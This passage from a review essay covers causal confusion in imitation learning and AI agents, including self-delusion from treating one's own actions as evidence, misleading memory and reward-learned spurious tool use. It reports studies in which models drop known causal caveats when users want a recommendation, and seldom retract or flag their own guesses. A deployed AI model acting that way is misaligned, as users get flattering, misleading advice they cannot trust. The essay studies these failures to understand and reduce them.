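| Imitator that follows the compass | 0.688 | 0.396 |
| Imitator that ignores it and copies the expert's mix of routes | 0.750 | 0.583 |

Feedback can't be the whole explanation. There is only one decision here, so errors can't build up, and the demonstrations include every combination of observations. Reweighting the demonstrations changes nothing, since following the compass is the best prediction in every situation.

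The same researchers built simulated mazes with a hidden wind and a misleading compass. After the wind changed, four ordinary imitation methods that used the compass never got a four-legged robot to the goal. Without the compass, the same methods succeeded in 74% to 91% of runs on the medium maze, compared with 88% for the expert. Before the wind changed, the two versions had looked equally good. On the hardest task, a humanoid in a large maze, removing the compass raised plain cloning's success rate only from 5% to 8%, but the expert managed just 7%. Tagor and colleagues knew which input to remove because they had the causal diagram, which someone learning from ordinary records would seldom have.

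### Whether scale cures it

If the experts' reasons are visible in the data and the only problem is too little data, larger models and more recordings should help. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, using more than 8,300 hours of people playing about 40 video games. They trained models of 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters to predict key presses and mouse movements from screen images and the player's earlier actions. To compare sizes, they used about 7,000 hours (500 million frames) and subsets as small as 6% of it.

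They began with a toy version of the brake-light problem. A small network sees whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake was on a step earlier, and three random numbers. It learns only from correct driving, in which obstacles last for several steps. The measure of success is

c = log p(brake | obstacle, no light) − log p(brake | light, no obstacle)

A network that brakes with probability 0.9 when there is an obstacle and 0.09 when there is only the light has c = log 10, or about 2.3. A perfect policy has infinite c. A network without hidden layers could have represented the perfect policy but made no progress towards it in training. Networks with hidden layers learned to rely on the obstacle, and deeper ones learned faster.

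Nobody can list the true causes of every key press in a real game, so for the large models Yue and colleagues used a different score:

score(f) = Σ_b Σ_c KL( f(o_b,c , a_b,c), f(õ_b,c , a_b,c) )

Here f is the model's predicted distribution over the next action, o is the images, and a is the earlier actions. The altered images õ have some frames replaced by frames from another scene of the same game. The sums run over recordings b and over the equal stretches c that the researchers cut each recording into. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. A model that only repeated its last key press would score zero.

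The score rose with model size and the amount of data, except with the smallest data set, 30 million frames. The largest model also played best. In a simple shooting game, it landed 37 more hits than it took, compared with 24 more for the smallest model.

This is good evidence that scale reduces the copying of earlier actions. But the score measures reliance on images, and de Haan's brake light is in the image, so a policy that relied only on the light could score highly. The score also kept rising after models had begun to overfit, so at some points in training a model with 30 million frames outscored the same model with 500 million. The recordings were not entirely passive either. A little under 1% of the full data set came from people taking over when a policy got stuck, and in those situations the causes of an expert's actions and the cues that usually accompany them are likely to stop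 occurring together.

Robot policies can learn shortcuts even from a large data set. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes from many separate projects. When told in simulation to put a spoon on a towel, all three reached for a Coke can, a task from a different part of the collection. Each project had its own cameras, rooms and tasks, so a policy could identify the task from the scene's appearance and had little need for the instruction.

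They express the strength of this link as 4 / (C + 4) when two data sets share no viewpoints or tasks. C is the total variety of viewpoints and tasks within the two sets, in bits. If each set has one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the link is perfect. If each has four viewpoints and four tasks, equally common and freely combined, C is 8 and the strength falls to a third. Adding more data with the same mix of viewpoints and tasks doesn't change C.

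A test on a real robot arm supported this. The researchers took π0, a policy trained on large robot data sets, and trained it further on one object filmed from one viewpoint and a second object filmed from another. When they swapped the viewpoints, the policy succeeded in only 20% of trials and often went for the wrong object. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised success to 75% and removed the shortcut. In simulation, however, increasing the viewpoints from 2 to 10 while giving each task its own viewpoint cut another policy's success under new combinations of task and viewpoint to zero.

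The problem persisted in November 2026, when Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) reviewed work on robot policies in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*. They found that each shortcut had needed its own fix, and that the only general remedy was the burdensome one of questioning an expert during use. They also describe a case that they say no amount of data removes. A small network learns to correct a large policy by predicting the difference between a human operator's action and the policy's. If the network also receives the policy's action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly and must then learn the operator's whole behaviour from scratch. Their theorem shows that predicting the difference with this input has the same solutions as learning the operator's behaviour directly. This fault differs somewhat from following a brake light, and it does damage because the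 network is small and has few corrections to learn from. Withholding the policy's action was part of a method that raised success at inserting a plug from 10% to 53% with two hours of human data.

### From robots to written decisions

These studies found that policies trained with the same kind of objective as a language model can predict an expert very well and still act badly. None of them tested a language model imitating written decisions, so extending the finding to case notes and server logs is an inference. It is most plausible where the expert's reason was never written down.

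Suppose doctors at one hospital order a blood culture and then start antibiotics when a patient's appearance worries them, but their notes record only the culture and the antibiotics. A model trained on those notes would learn that antibiotics follow cultures. At a hospital that takes cultures from everyone, it might prescribe antibiotics for everyone. Training it on more notes from the first hospital wouldn't correct this, however many there were.

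Text often includes the writer's reasons, which camera recordings never capture. The gameplay study gives a small example of text supplying what imitation had missed. In one maze, a player must press three red buttons to open a door. Without text, the models never pressed all three, but they succeeded much more often when given the instruction "press the red button". However, a stated reason helps only if it is the real one and the model uses it, and the robot policies did not use the instruction they were given.

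Language model agents also differ from pure clones because developers usually train them further with rewards. In de Haan's experiments, tens of episodes of reward were enough to discard a misleading input. But those inputs were few and mostly separate, while the distractions in a written record are mixed in with everything else. Current general models may also avoid some faults of purpose-built robot policies. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, reached 99.6% on selected simulated robot tasks using only prompt engineering. A success rate doesn't show which inputs the model relied on, but a model that ignored its instructions could hardly have scored so well on varied tasks.

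Copying may carry over more directly. An agent's context usually contains its earlier commands word for word, so it doesn't need to infer its last action, and people working through a log often repeat the same command. Both of Wen's conditions can therefore hold. These experiments don't show whether this makes language model agents repeat themselves when they should change course.

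## Treating one's own actions as evidence

An agent's earlier commands can also mislead it about the world. Each action in someone else's log is a clue to the situation, because the person had a reason for it. If an engineer restarted a server, the server had probably stopped responding. But if the agent restarted the server itself, as a guess, the command is not evidence that anything was wrong. Self-delusion, or auto-suggestive delusion, is the error of treating one's own action as evidence about hidden facts.

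### The prize and the frog

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain the error with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records that list only which box the expert opened and what was inside. Let θ be the box with the prize, a the box opened, and O = 1 the event of finding the prize. The records follow three rules:

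- P(θ) = 1/2 for each box
- P(a | θ) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise
- P(O = 1 | θ, a) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise

The model predicts the expert as well as anyone could without knowing θ. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a 1/2 probability of being opened. Once the expert opens a box, the model predicts the prize with certainty, P(O = 1 | a) = 1, and is always right.

Now the model takes the expert's place and draws its action from its own forecast, so it opens each box half the time. Suppose it draws box 1. Its context now contains the choice of box 1, and in every record it has seen, the prize followed. It therefore expects the prize with certainty, and would have done so for box 2 as well. The adjustment formula gives the true chance:

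P(O = 1 | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(O = 1 | θ, a) P(θ) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

The mistake lies in how the model updates its probabilities for θ. After an action a and a result o, the two ways of updating are as follows, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The second formula leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would take this action if θ were true. The expert's action is evidence about θ, but a model that doesn't know θ is equally likely to choose the action whatever θ is, so the term should drop out when the model acts. Both formulas use the result o as evidence, so an agent can still learn from the results of its actions.

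With noisier experts and results, the first formula can even turn failure into encouragement. Ortega and colleagues simulate five slot machines, one of which pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model imitates this expert without knowing which machine is best. Each time it plays a machine, the odds that this machine is the best, compared with any one of the others, change by these factors:

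| | The machine pays | It doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice read as the expert's | × 18 | × 2 |
| Own choice treated as an intervention | × 3 | ÷ 3 |

After one losing play, the probability that the chosen machine is the best should fall from 20% to 8%. A model that treats its own choice as if the expert had made it raises the probability to 33%. In one simulated run of 20 rounds, such a model played the same wrong machine 19 times, although the machine paid out only five times. The model settled on the best machine in one of three runs. When it treated its choices as interventions, it played the best machine in at least four of the last five rounds in all three runs. These six runs are only an illustration, but the factors in the table follow from the probabilities alone.

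### When the error disappears

The position of the prize is a confounder because it influences both the expert's choice and the result. Even so, Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion unrelated to "observational confounding", citing work on learners that rely on misleading features of what they observe. An example is a policy that learns the wrong rule from its recordings and brakes because the brake light is on. The two-box model has learned to predict the expert correctly and goes wrong only when its own choice replaces the expert's, so a larger model or more records of the same kind would not help.

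The error vanishes if the model's observations reveal θ, directly or indirectly, because the action then adds no information about θ. The error is small if the observations nearly reveal θ. For example, an agent that can read a server's error log has little reason to infer the fault from its own last command.

An agent can also sometimes be right to infer a fact from its own action. If somebody put the prize into whichever box the model chose, the choice would cause the prize to be there. Ortega and colleagues use this variant to show that the correct update depends on the causal order, which can't be determined from the probabilities alone. An agent that picks a port number for a new program and writes it into the configuration can rely on that number later. It can't rely on its guess about which port a colleague's program already uses, though the sentence in its context may look much the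 same.

Each word a language model writes is an action that becomes part of its context. The words in a person's text are evidence of what that person knew, but the model's own words are evidence only if it had information to base them on when it wrote them.

### Training with an informed expert

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy that requires a simulated task, an expert who sees θ, and a learner who doesn't. At each step the learner predicts the expert's action, draws its own action from that prediction, and takes it. The expert then reveals the action it would have taken, ā, and the learner receives a penalty of −log P(ā | history). They call this a counterfactual signal because it concerns an action that nobody took. For results they use a factual signal. The learner predicts what it will observe and receives a penalty of −log P(o | history), where o is the observation that follows.

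In the two-box game, the learner opens box 1 equally often whether or not the prize is there, so it learns from the factual signal that box 1 contains the prize half the time. If the game continues with the prize in the same place, it learns from the counterfactual signal to switch boxes after finding a frog.

The expert must know θ to say which box was right, and recordings can't replace the expert. Suppose the recorded expert opened box 2 but the learner picks box 1. The recording no longer fits what has happened. Switching to a recording that begins with box 1 doesn't work either, because the prize was in box 1 in all of those. The procedure involves asking an expert, much as DAgger does, but DAgger's advantage shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, while the bias from a hidden θ remains however good the learner is. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings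 alone as an open problem.

Developers of language models now use informed teachers of a similar kind. In on-policy self-distillation, a model attempts a problem, and a copy of the same model that has been given the solution scores each token (a word or part of one) of the attempt. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, count more than two hundred works on the method and its offshoots. The method can match reinforcement learning on mathematics while generating far less text, but it can also make a model perform worse. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model this way, and its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell by about 40%. Reinforcement learning raised the score slightly, from 54.7 to 56.0.

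They trace the drop to lost expressions of doubt. Without help, the model used words such as "wait" and "maybe" 182.5 times per answer. Given the full solution, it used them 8.8 times. They then trained the model on 800 correct answers that it had written itself:

| Score after training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.8 | 37.9 | 92.2 |
| On answers written without help | 51.0 | 40.0 | 90.9 |
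| On answers written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 65.5 |

Every training answer was correct, so the errors can't have come from wrong answers in the training data. The writer had the solution and never needed to check anything, and the student learned to write the same way without having the solution. Ortega and colleagues' remedy stops the learner from drawing false conclusions from its own actions, but it doesn't teach the learner to find out θ either, because an expert who already knows θ never shows how. If the two-box game also let players pay a little to look inside, the expert would never look, and its student would not learn to.

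Robert and Qader borrow a criterion from robotics, which says that giving the teacher extra information is safe if the student can infer that information from what it will see once deployed. This closely matches the condition under which self-delusion disappears. The harm also varies by subject, since the same method quickly improved results in chemistry.

*PAST* (2026) gives an example in which a student learns nothing from a perfect teacher. The student writes a string of bits, and a checker accepts the string only if all the bits are the same. A student that writes ten bits at random passes once in 512 attempts on average. The teacher knows a hidden bit and always writes it, so its strings always pass. But nothing the student has written reveals the hidden bit, so its best prediction of the teacher remains 50/50 for each bit, and it keeps writing at random. A clone trained on the teacher's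 finished strings would do better. It would choose the first bit at random, treat it as the teacher's bit, repeat it, and always pass. Treating a guess as fact does no harm when the task requires only consistency, as when an agent picks a port number for a new program and has to use the same one throughout.

### Retraining on real results

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a remedy that needs no expert. The paper illustrates the problem with a stock trader who can tell from private information whether a price is about to rise or fall, buys or sells accordingly, and always profits. A model trained only on the trades and the profits will buy or sell at random, predict a profit every time, and lose half the time.

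The remedy is to let the model trade, record the real outcomes, and retrain it on those records. Since the model's choices did not depend on the private information, its trades amount to a randomised trial of buying and selling. The frequencies it learns from them are therefore interventional, and it will predict a profit half the time. This requires only that the outcomes are real and that the hidden fact varies independently of the model's choice. Retraining a model on its own text without any outcomes would confirm its errors, as Ortega and colleagues warn.

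Douglas and colleagues tested the remedy with a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, and a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The correct setting of the first ten never changes, while that of the last five is random and known only to the experts in the training data. The researchers measured delusion as the divergence between the model's probability that the lock is now open and the true probability. Retraining reduced it from 1.386 to 0.177. (A model that was certain of success when the true chance was one in four would score 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4.) The model had mostly learned to stop expecting success, since it opened the lock only slightly more often, in 17.1% of games compared with 16.3%.

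A related error concerns the agent's own future actions. In a three-round game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win, a sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. A model learns from players who choose at random, and its designers then ask it for the moves of a player who wins.

A random player starts with a diamond and wins with probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, and starts with a heart and wins with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Only 1/3 of winners therefore started with a diamond, so the model starts with one only 1/3 of the time. Yet it would win every game it started with a diamond, because it would always play two more, as all winners who started that way did. Its first move suits a player who will play the rest of the game at random. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence.

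Retraining on its own games corrects this gradually. In the first batch, 1/3 of games start with a diamond and all of those win, while 2/3 start with a heart and half of those win. Both openings therefore supply 1/3 of all games as wins, so among winning games the diamond's share is now 1/2. Each further round doubles the odds of starting with a diamond:

| | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
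| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model asked to play like a winner | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Retrained once | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Retrained twice | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Retrained three times | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining converges on an optimal policy in any finite game that ends in success or failure, provided the first policy gives every action some probability. Convergence can be slow. In a game with a single move, each round multiplies the odds of choosing one action over another by the ratio of their success rates. If one action succeeds 51% of the time and the other 50%, the odds of choosing the better one take about 35 rounds to double.

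One experiment used a Decision Transformer, a model trained on sequences of moves and results that can be asked for moves that go with a good result. It was trained on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses and asked for wins against a random opponent. Counting a draw as half a win, it scored 0.71 when moving first and 0.62 when moving second. Two rounds of retraining on 10,000 of its own games raised these scores to 0.83 and 0.68. Measured incoherence fell after the first round but rose again after the second, so the better scores can't simply be credited to greater coherence. The rise doesn't contradict the theory behind the experiment, which guarantees coherence only in the limit.

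### Language models and their own guesses

Current language model agents have usually been trained with reinforcement learning on their own actions and the results those actions produced in tools and tests. By this reasoning, they should be less prone to self-delusion than models trained only to continue text, at least in situations like those in their training. Douglas and colleagues left language models to later work. Other researchers have since measured similar behaviour, mostly in models from 2024 and 2025.

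The experiment closest to the two boxes is by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, and then asked for a final answer. They left the first answer visible in some trials and hid it in others. The model changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the first was hidden, but in only 13.1% when it was visible. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence. A single letter that the model wrote itself is not new evidence about geography, so the increase in confidence has the form of self-delusion. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview had the same bias, even though o1-preview was an early reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning. The bias has limits, since the models also gave contrary advice more weight than it deserved.

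Hiding the model's first answer is important because a model may repeat an answer without treating it as evidence. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that models seldom retract wrong answers, and that they fail to do so when their internal states represent the answer as true. Such a model may be drawing on the same faulty memory both times.

A similar doubt applies to longer reasoning. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses the rule of probability that a rational reasoner can't predict the direction of its next change of mind, because if it could, it would have changed its mind already. In the study, a second model rated how strongly each answer favoured a claim at the start and end of the reasoning. The models tended to move further towards whichever side they had started on, and this tendency was associated with less accurate forecasts. It could come from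 models treating their own early sentences as evidence, but a model that begins cautiously and then states its full view would show it too.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same wrong statement either in the model's own turn or in the user's. Averaged over 14 open models without reasoning training, moving the error into the model's turn cut the rate of correct final answers by 64.5%. Reasoning models showed little or no such gap. Qwen3-32B recovered from errors in its own turn in 4.5% of cases with its thinking mode off and 89.4% with it on. Adding "Wait" after the error raised its recovery rate with thinking off to 79.3%. The model could evidently find these errors, but usually continued as the writer of a finished answer would. Tsui planted the errors, so the 64.5% is not an estimate of how often this happens in use. When models saw their own natural mistakes presented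 as a user's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

Mistakes in a model's history can also make it worse at the next step. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with numbers attached and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They then rewrote the history to contain more or fewer errors. The more errors there were, the worse the models did at turn 100, even though the scoring judged each new addition separately. Very large models had this problem too. The hidden fact here is the writer's skill. A record full of errors usually comes from a careless person, so a good predictor of text will continue it carelessly. Easier steps may be safe. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models could reliably keep a counter that went up by one each turn.

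With thinking enabled, Qwen3 models were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. This fits the prediction about reinforcement learning but doesn't confirm it. Sinha and colleagues point out that these models also don't see their earlier reasoning, and that they worked on each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Deleting old turns also helped ordinary models, but an agent on a long job often can't delete them because it needs its earlier findings.

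The evidence from such jobs is less exact. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that errors that built on earlier errors contributed to about 20% of the failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text). *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) traced research agents' false claims to the earlier claims they relied on. For Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the original errors came in the first third of the work. Some of this imbalance is to be expected, because early errors have more later steps to affect.

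An agent could avoid building on a guess if it had marked the guess as a guess. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested whether models do this, using questions that left out what they referred to, so that a model had to ask or assume something. Of 471 attempted answers, only 27 stated the assumption or mentioned that something was missing, and 52% of the 471 were wrong. In an agent's context, the other 444 would look like answers to complete questions.

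## Correlations picked up from prompts, memory and rewards

The tables and logs that people give an agent can mislead it, as its own guesses can. So can the records of past jobs that many agents look up. Training with rewards can also teach a model new associations. All of this happens after pretraining, so even a model that learned nothing false from its pretraining text could pick up a spurious association in any of these ways.

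### Data in the context

Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, tested small models on artificial worlds for which the right answers are known. Each world is a structural causal model with 5 to 12 variables. In the test worlds, a hidden variable Z pushes X up and Y down, while X itself pushes Y up:

X = ρA tanh(Z) + √(1 − ρ²) U

Y = −ρB tanh(Z) + C tanh(X) + 0.3U

A, B and C set the strengths of the links, U is random noise, and ρ, the strength of the confounding, is 0.9. In one of these worlds, the correlation between X and Y was −0.86 when nobody set X, but setting X higher raised Y. The correlation and the effect of X on Y had opposite signs in all 50 test worlds, as in Simpson's paradox.

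A model with 25.7 million parameters read a few records from a world and then predicted Y for five values of X set from outside. Xun fitted a line to the five predictions. A slope above 0.05 counted as right, a slope below −0.05 as reversed, and anything between as flat. Each row of the table is a separate model, trained by the same recipe on contexts of the kind shown:

| Records in the context | Right | Flat | Reversed |
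|---|---|---|---|
| Observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Four observational, two interventional | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventional only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The records are noisy enough that even a perfect reader would get the sign wrong in about 9% of worlds, so the four reversals in the last row are no more than chance would produce. The first row is also unsurprising, because no one can infer the effect from observational records when Z is hidden. Following the correlation is then a sensible guess, since most pairs of variables in these worlds aren't confounded. The middle row is more troubling because the model had the evidence it needed and still often chose the wrong direction.

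Training on more interventional data did not correct the wrong sign of the model's predicted slope when the context held only observational records. As Xun raised the share of interventional examples in training from 0 to 100%, the size of the slope grew from 0.169 to 0.384. The model had learned from training how large effects tend to be, but it took their direction from the records in its context.

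Changing the context worked better. When Xun removed the observational records from the mixed model's context, the model got the sign right in 7 of 9 worlds, and its average slope rose from −0.09 to +0.56 times the true slope. Doubling the interventional records without removing the observational ones didn't help. In another test, Xun kept four interventional records and varied the number of observational ones. Over the same 37 worlds, the model was right in 31 with one observational record, 22 with two and 17 with four, while its reversals rose from 1 to 3 to 11. Replacing the numbers in the observational records with zeros restored most of the right answers, so the records' content caused the harm, not their format.

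Xun sums this up as "the capability lives in the weights; the switch lives in the context." That may overstate the model's capability, because X raised Y in every training world, and a model that always predicted a rise would have scored 50 out of 50. Xun tested this on problems adapted from CLadder, a set of textbook causal questions. The effect was negative in 27 of them, but the interventional-only model predicted a rise in 24 of those and the mixed model in 25. Part of the improvement from removing the records may therefore have come from a habit of predicting a rise.

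Xun then retrained both models on a harder version, in which effects could have either sign. On worlds like those in its training, the interventional-only model learned to infer the direction of the effect, with an average slope of 0.74 of the true one. The mixed model's average was −0.06, so it had learned nothing useful from its interventional records. A better context could not help, because the model lacked the ability.

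The problem also appeared in a model of 0.93 billion parameters, 36 times as large. With mixed records, it reversed the effect in 14 of the 44 worlds where it gave a readable answer, compared with 3 of 50 for a model of the same size with interventional records only. But the interventional-only model was right in only 14 worlds and flat in 33, so neither model had learned the task well. Both are also far smaller than the models people use as agents, and they read only numbers from one family of invented worlds. The experiments are good evidence that observational records can outweigh interventional ones, but we can infer little from them about how often this happens in a current agent.

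### Filtering the evidence

The obvious remedy is to sort the records by how they were produced and show the agent only the interventional ones when it chooses an action. This makes most sense when a likely confounder is missing from the records and someone has run a decent experiment. It helps only if some interventional records remain after the sorting. When Xun trained a model with no records at all, the reversals disappeared, but its response to X nearly disappeared too (a slope of 0.018). Filtering can also discard good evidence. The kidney-stone table is observational, but an agent that adjusts it for stone size gets a better answer than it would from a trial with six patients.

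The filter also has to separate interventional records from those that only appear interventional. Suppose an agent has a language model simulate two groups of patients, one taking vitamins and one not, and compares their health. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) explains that changing the treatment in such a prompt can also change other traits of the simulated patients. In the model's training text, people who take vitamins may also exercise more, so the simulated vitamin-takers may exercise more too. The comparison is then confounded, even though the agent set the treatment itself. Describing the patients more fully leaves fewer traits for the model to fill in.

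Large models can often detect when data don't support a causal claim, but their responses don't always point this out. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested four models on six business scenarios, each with a correlation that has an obvious alternative explanation. In one, firms that adopted AI agents hold fewer meetings, but they may have adopted the agents because they already wanted fewer meetings. The study gave each model the same facts with two different requests, one for an academic examination and one for advice to present at a management meeting. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder.

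| Cautious responses | Academic | Management advice | Advice, after a request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

The last column comes from a second run, in which the first responses were about as incautious as in the first run. Nearly all the cautious advice came from one scenario, which asked how to judge the matter. In the other five, where the user wanted a recommendation or a way to justify one, only 1 response in 200 was cautious. The request to reconsider was a single sentence: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." It added no facts, so the models must already have been able to find the problems.

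Part of the gap comes from the wording, because only the academic prompt reminded models about causes, by asking for an examination "from the perspective of causal relationships". Claude Opus 4.7 scored all the responses, including its own, though Okumura agreed with 90% of its scores in a sample of 50. The scores don't measure whether the advice was bad. A manager could follow an incautious recommendation to try a cheap tool and lose very little. Even so, an agent usually gets requests without such a reminder, and there may be nobody to ask it to think again.

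### Lessons from past episodes

Many agents save notes about finished jobs and retrieve the ones that resemble the current job. These notes are observational data about the agent's own past, and retrieval by resemblance doesn't distinguish what made a job succeed from what happened to be there at the time. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) tests this with 21,972 misleading pairs drawn from household tasks, science experiments, long conversations and online shopping. The pairs came about in different ways:

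- **A recorded confounder.** Agents that go to the fridge first succeed more often, with a correlation of 0.62. This falls to 0.03 once the type of task is held fixed.
- **An unrecorded confounder.** Well-tuned agents search a room in a spiral and also tend to succeed. The notes say nothing about tuning, so the spiral looks like the reason.
- **Selection.** A shop's search engine ranks an item highly if it fits the request or if it is cheap. An agent that remembers only highly ranked items sees a link between price and fit that the full catalogue doesn't have.

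The last of these is called collider bias. A collider is a variable that two others both influence. An agent that saves only its successes introduces the same bias into its own records.

The researchers put notes with these patterns into four memory systems and measured how often the model's reasoning followed them. These are the results for Qwen3.6-27B on the household tasks:

| | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Misled by recorded confounder | Misled by unrecorded confounder | Misled by selection |
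|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52% | 11% | 7% | 16% |
| A-Mem | 76% | 40% | 62% | 33% |
| Mem0 | 64% | 45% | 68% | 38% |
| G-Memory | 69% | 48% | 74% | 42% |
| AriGraph | 86% | 53% | 77% | 46% |

AriGraph helped the model most on ordinary tasks and also misled it most. A system that finds relevant notes well will also find misleading ones well, because it uses the same kind of matching for both.

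These percentages aren't rates for ordinary use, because the researchers planted the notes. Some of the questions are also poor tests of causal reasoning. One asks whether a task will succeed given that the agent went to the fridge first, which is a question about association, and "yes" is a reasonable forecast if the type of task is unknown. Asking whether the agent should keep searching in a spiral is a much better test. The shopping example has another fault. Among highly ranked items, the cheap ones would normally be less likely to fit, because their price already explains their rank, yet the benchmark treats "yes, it fits" as the answer suggested by the misleading pattern.

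The proposed remedy, CAMEL, works on the embeddings that memory systems use to compare notes. Notes written at the same step of a job share a setting, such as the room and the task. CAMEL subtracts the average embedding of the notes already written in that step, which should remove the setting and leave what is particular to each note. When the agent looks something up, CAMEL ranks a note lower if its embedding lies far along directions that mainly distinguish one step from another. It also saves a note if it is new, whether or not the job succeeded.

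With Llama 4 and G-Memory on the household tasks, CAMEL cut the share of answers misled by an unrecorded confounder from 58% to 38% and raised accuracy on ordinary tasks from 83% to 91%. With AriGraph on the shopping tasks, the model was still misled 62% of the time, down from 82%. CAMEL makes no extra calls to the language model, but it never checks whether following a note improves the result. It assumes that whatever notes from one step have in common is irrelevant. It leaves the first note in each step unchanged because there is nothing yet to subtract.

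### Giving credit to a lesson

Some agents credit each note in memory with the results of the decisions that used it. *MemTrial* (Wu, Cai and Wang, 2026) shows how this goes wrong for agents that manage investments. Suppose a note improves a portfolio's monthly return by 0.2 points. If the agent uses it in a month when the market rises 5%, it credits the note with a gain of roughly 5%, and if the market falls 5%, with a loss of about that size. Across three sets of real market data, one of them tested in two versions, a note's credit had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the market's return, but only between −0.03 and 0.11 with the difference the note made.

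Wu and colleagues measure what a lesson changes by having the model draft the same decision several times. The agent retrieves four lessons and writes eight drafts, one for each combination with an even number of them (none, any two, or all four). Each lesson is therefore in half the drafts. Its contribution is

c = (average result of the drafts with the lesson) − (average result of the drafts without it)

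All eight drafts face the same market, so its overall movement cancels out. The usual credit is the average result of the drafts with the lesson. This equals the average of all eight plus c/2, and the first term far outweighs the second.

In a simulation with lessons of known quality, the usual credit had a correlation of 0.08 with the lessons' true value after ten years of monthly decisions, while MemTrial's estimates reached 0.81. On the real markets, however, the lessons' measured contributions seldom predicted their later ones, so removing the confounding mainly showed that the lessons contained little worth learning. MemTrial acts on its estimates only once they have predicted results on new dates, and in two of the three data sets it did so for at most 0.6% of decisions. Most of the time it stayed close to an equal split between all assets, which is why it lost little. Other agents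 did almost as well when given the same fallback.

The method also depends on the investing agent being able to work out what a portfolio it didn't buy would have earned, which it can do if its trades are too small to move prices. An agent that repairs servers can't work out how well a repair it never made would have performed. It could instead choose at random, on each job, whether to use a note. This would be a small randomised trial, but it would take many jobs to give a clear answer.

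Random choice also has to be applied to the right thing. *RoMeRL* (2026) describes a "Memory-Reward Trap", in which a good result raises the estimated value of every note retrieved for the task, including those that contributed little. More exploration makes these estimates less noisy but does not remove the bias. The paper's proposed method reduces the agent's exposure to the trap but still relies on the overall result, so it does not fully solve the problem of crediting the right notes.

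### Rewards for the wrong reason

Reinforcement learning gives credit in much the same way, but changes the model's weights instead of a list of notes. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions, where web search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, where a Python interpreter is useful. They added an irrelevant cue to every factual question, such as a label that looked like a web index number. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

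Searching paid off on factual questions, and every factual question had the cue, so the model could learn to search in response to either. To find out which it had learned, the researchers gave it mathematics problems with and without the cue:

| Cue used in training | Problems | Searches with cue | Searches without cue | With cue, after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index label | DeepMath (hard) | 22.6% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
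| | GSM8K (school level) | 40.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Label reading "reference" | DeepMath | 9.5% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| | GSM8K | 21.3% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Instruction on answer format | DeepMath | 23.4% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

A model trained without cues searched in under 4% of these problems, even when a cue was present. The fault can be hard to notice from the answers. With the web index label, the model trained with cues searched on 40% of the school-level problems, but its accuracy was only 1.4 points lower than without the label. A reward for right answers does little to discourage searches whose results the model ignores.

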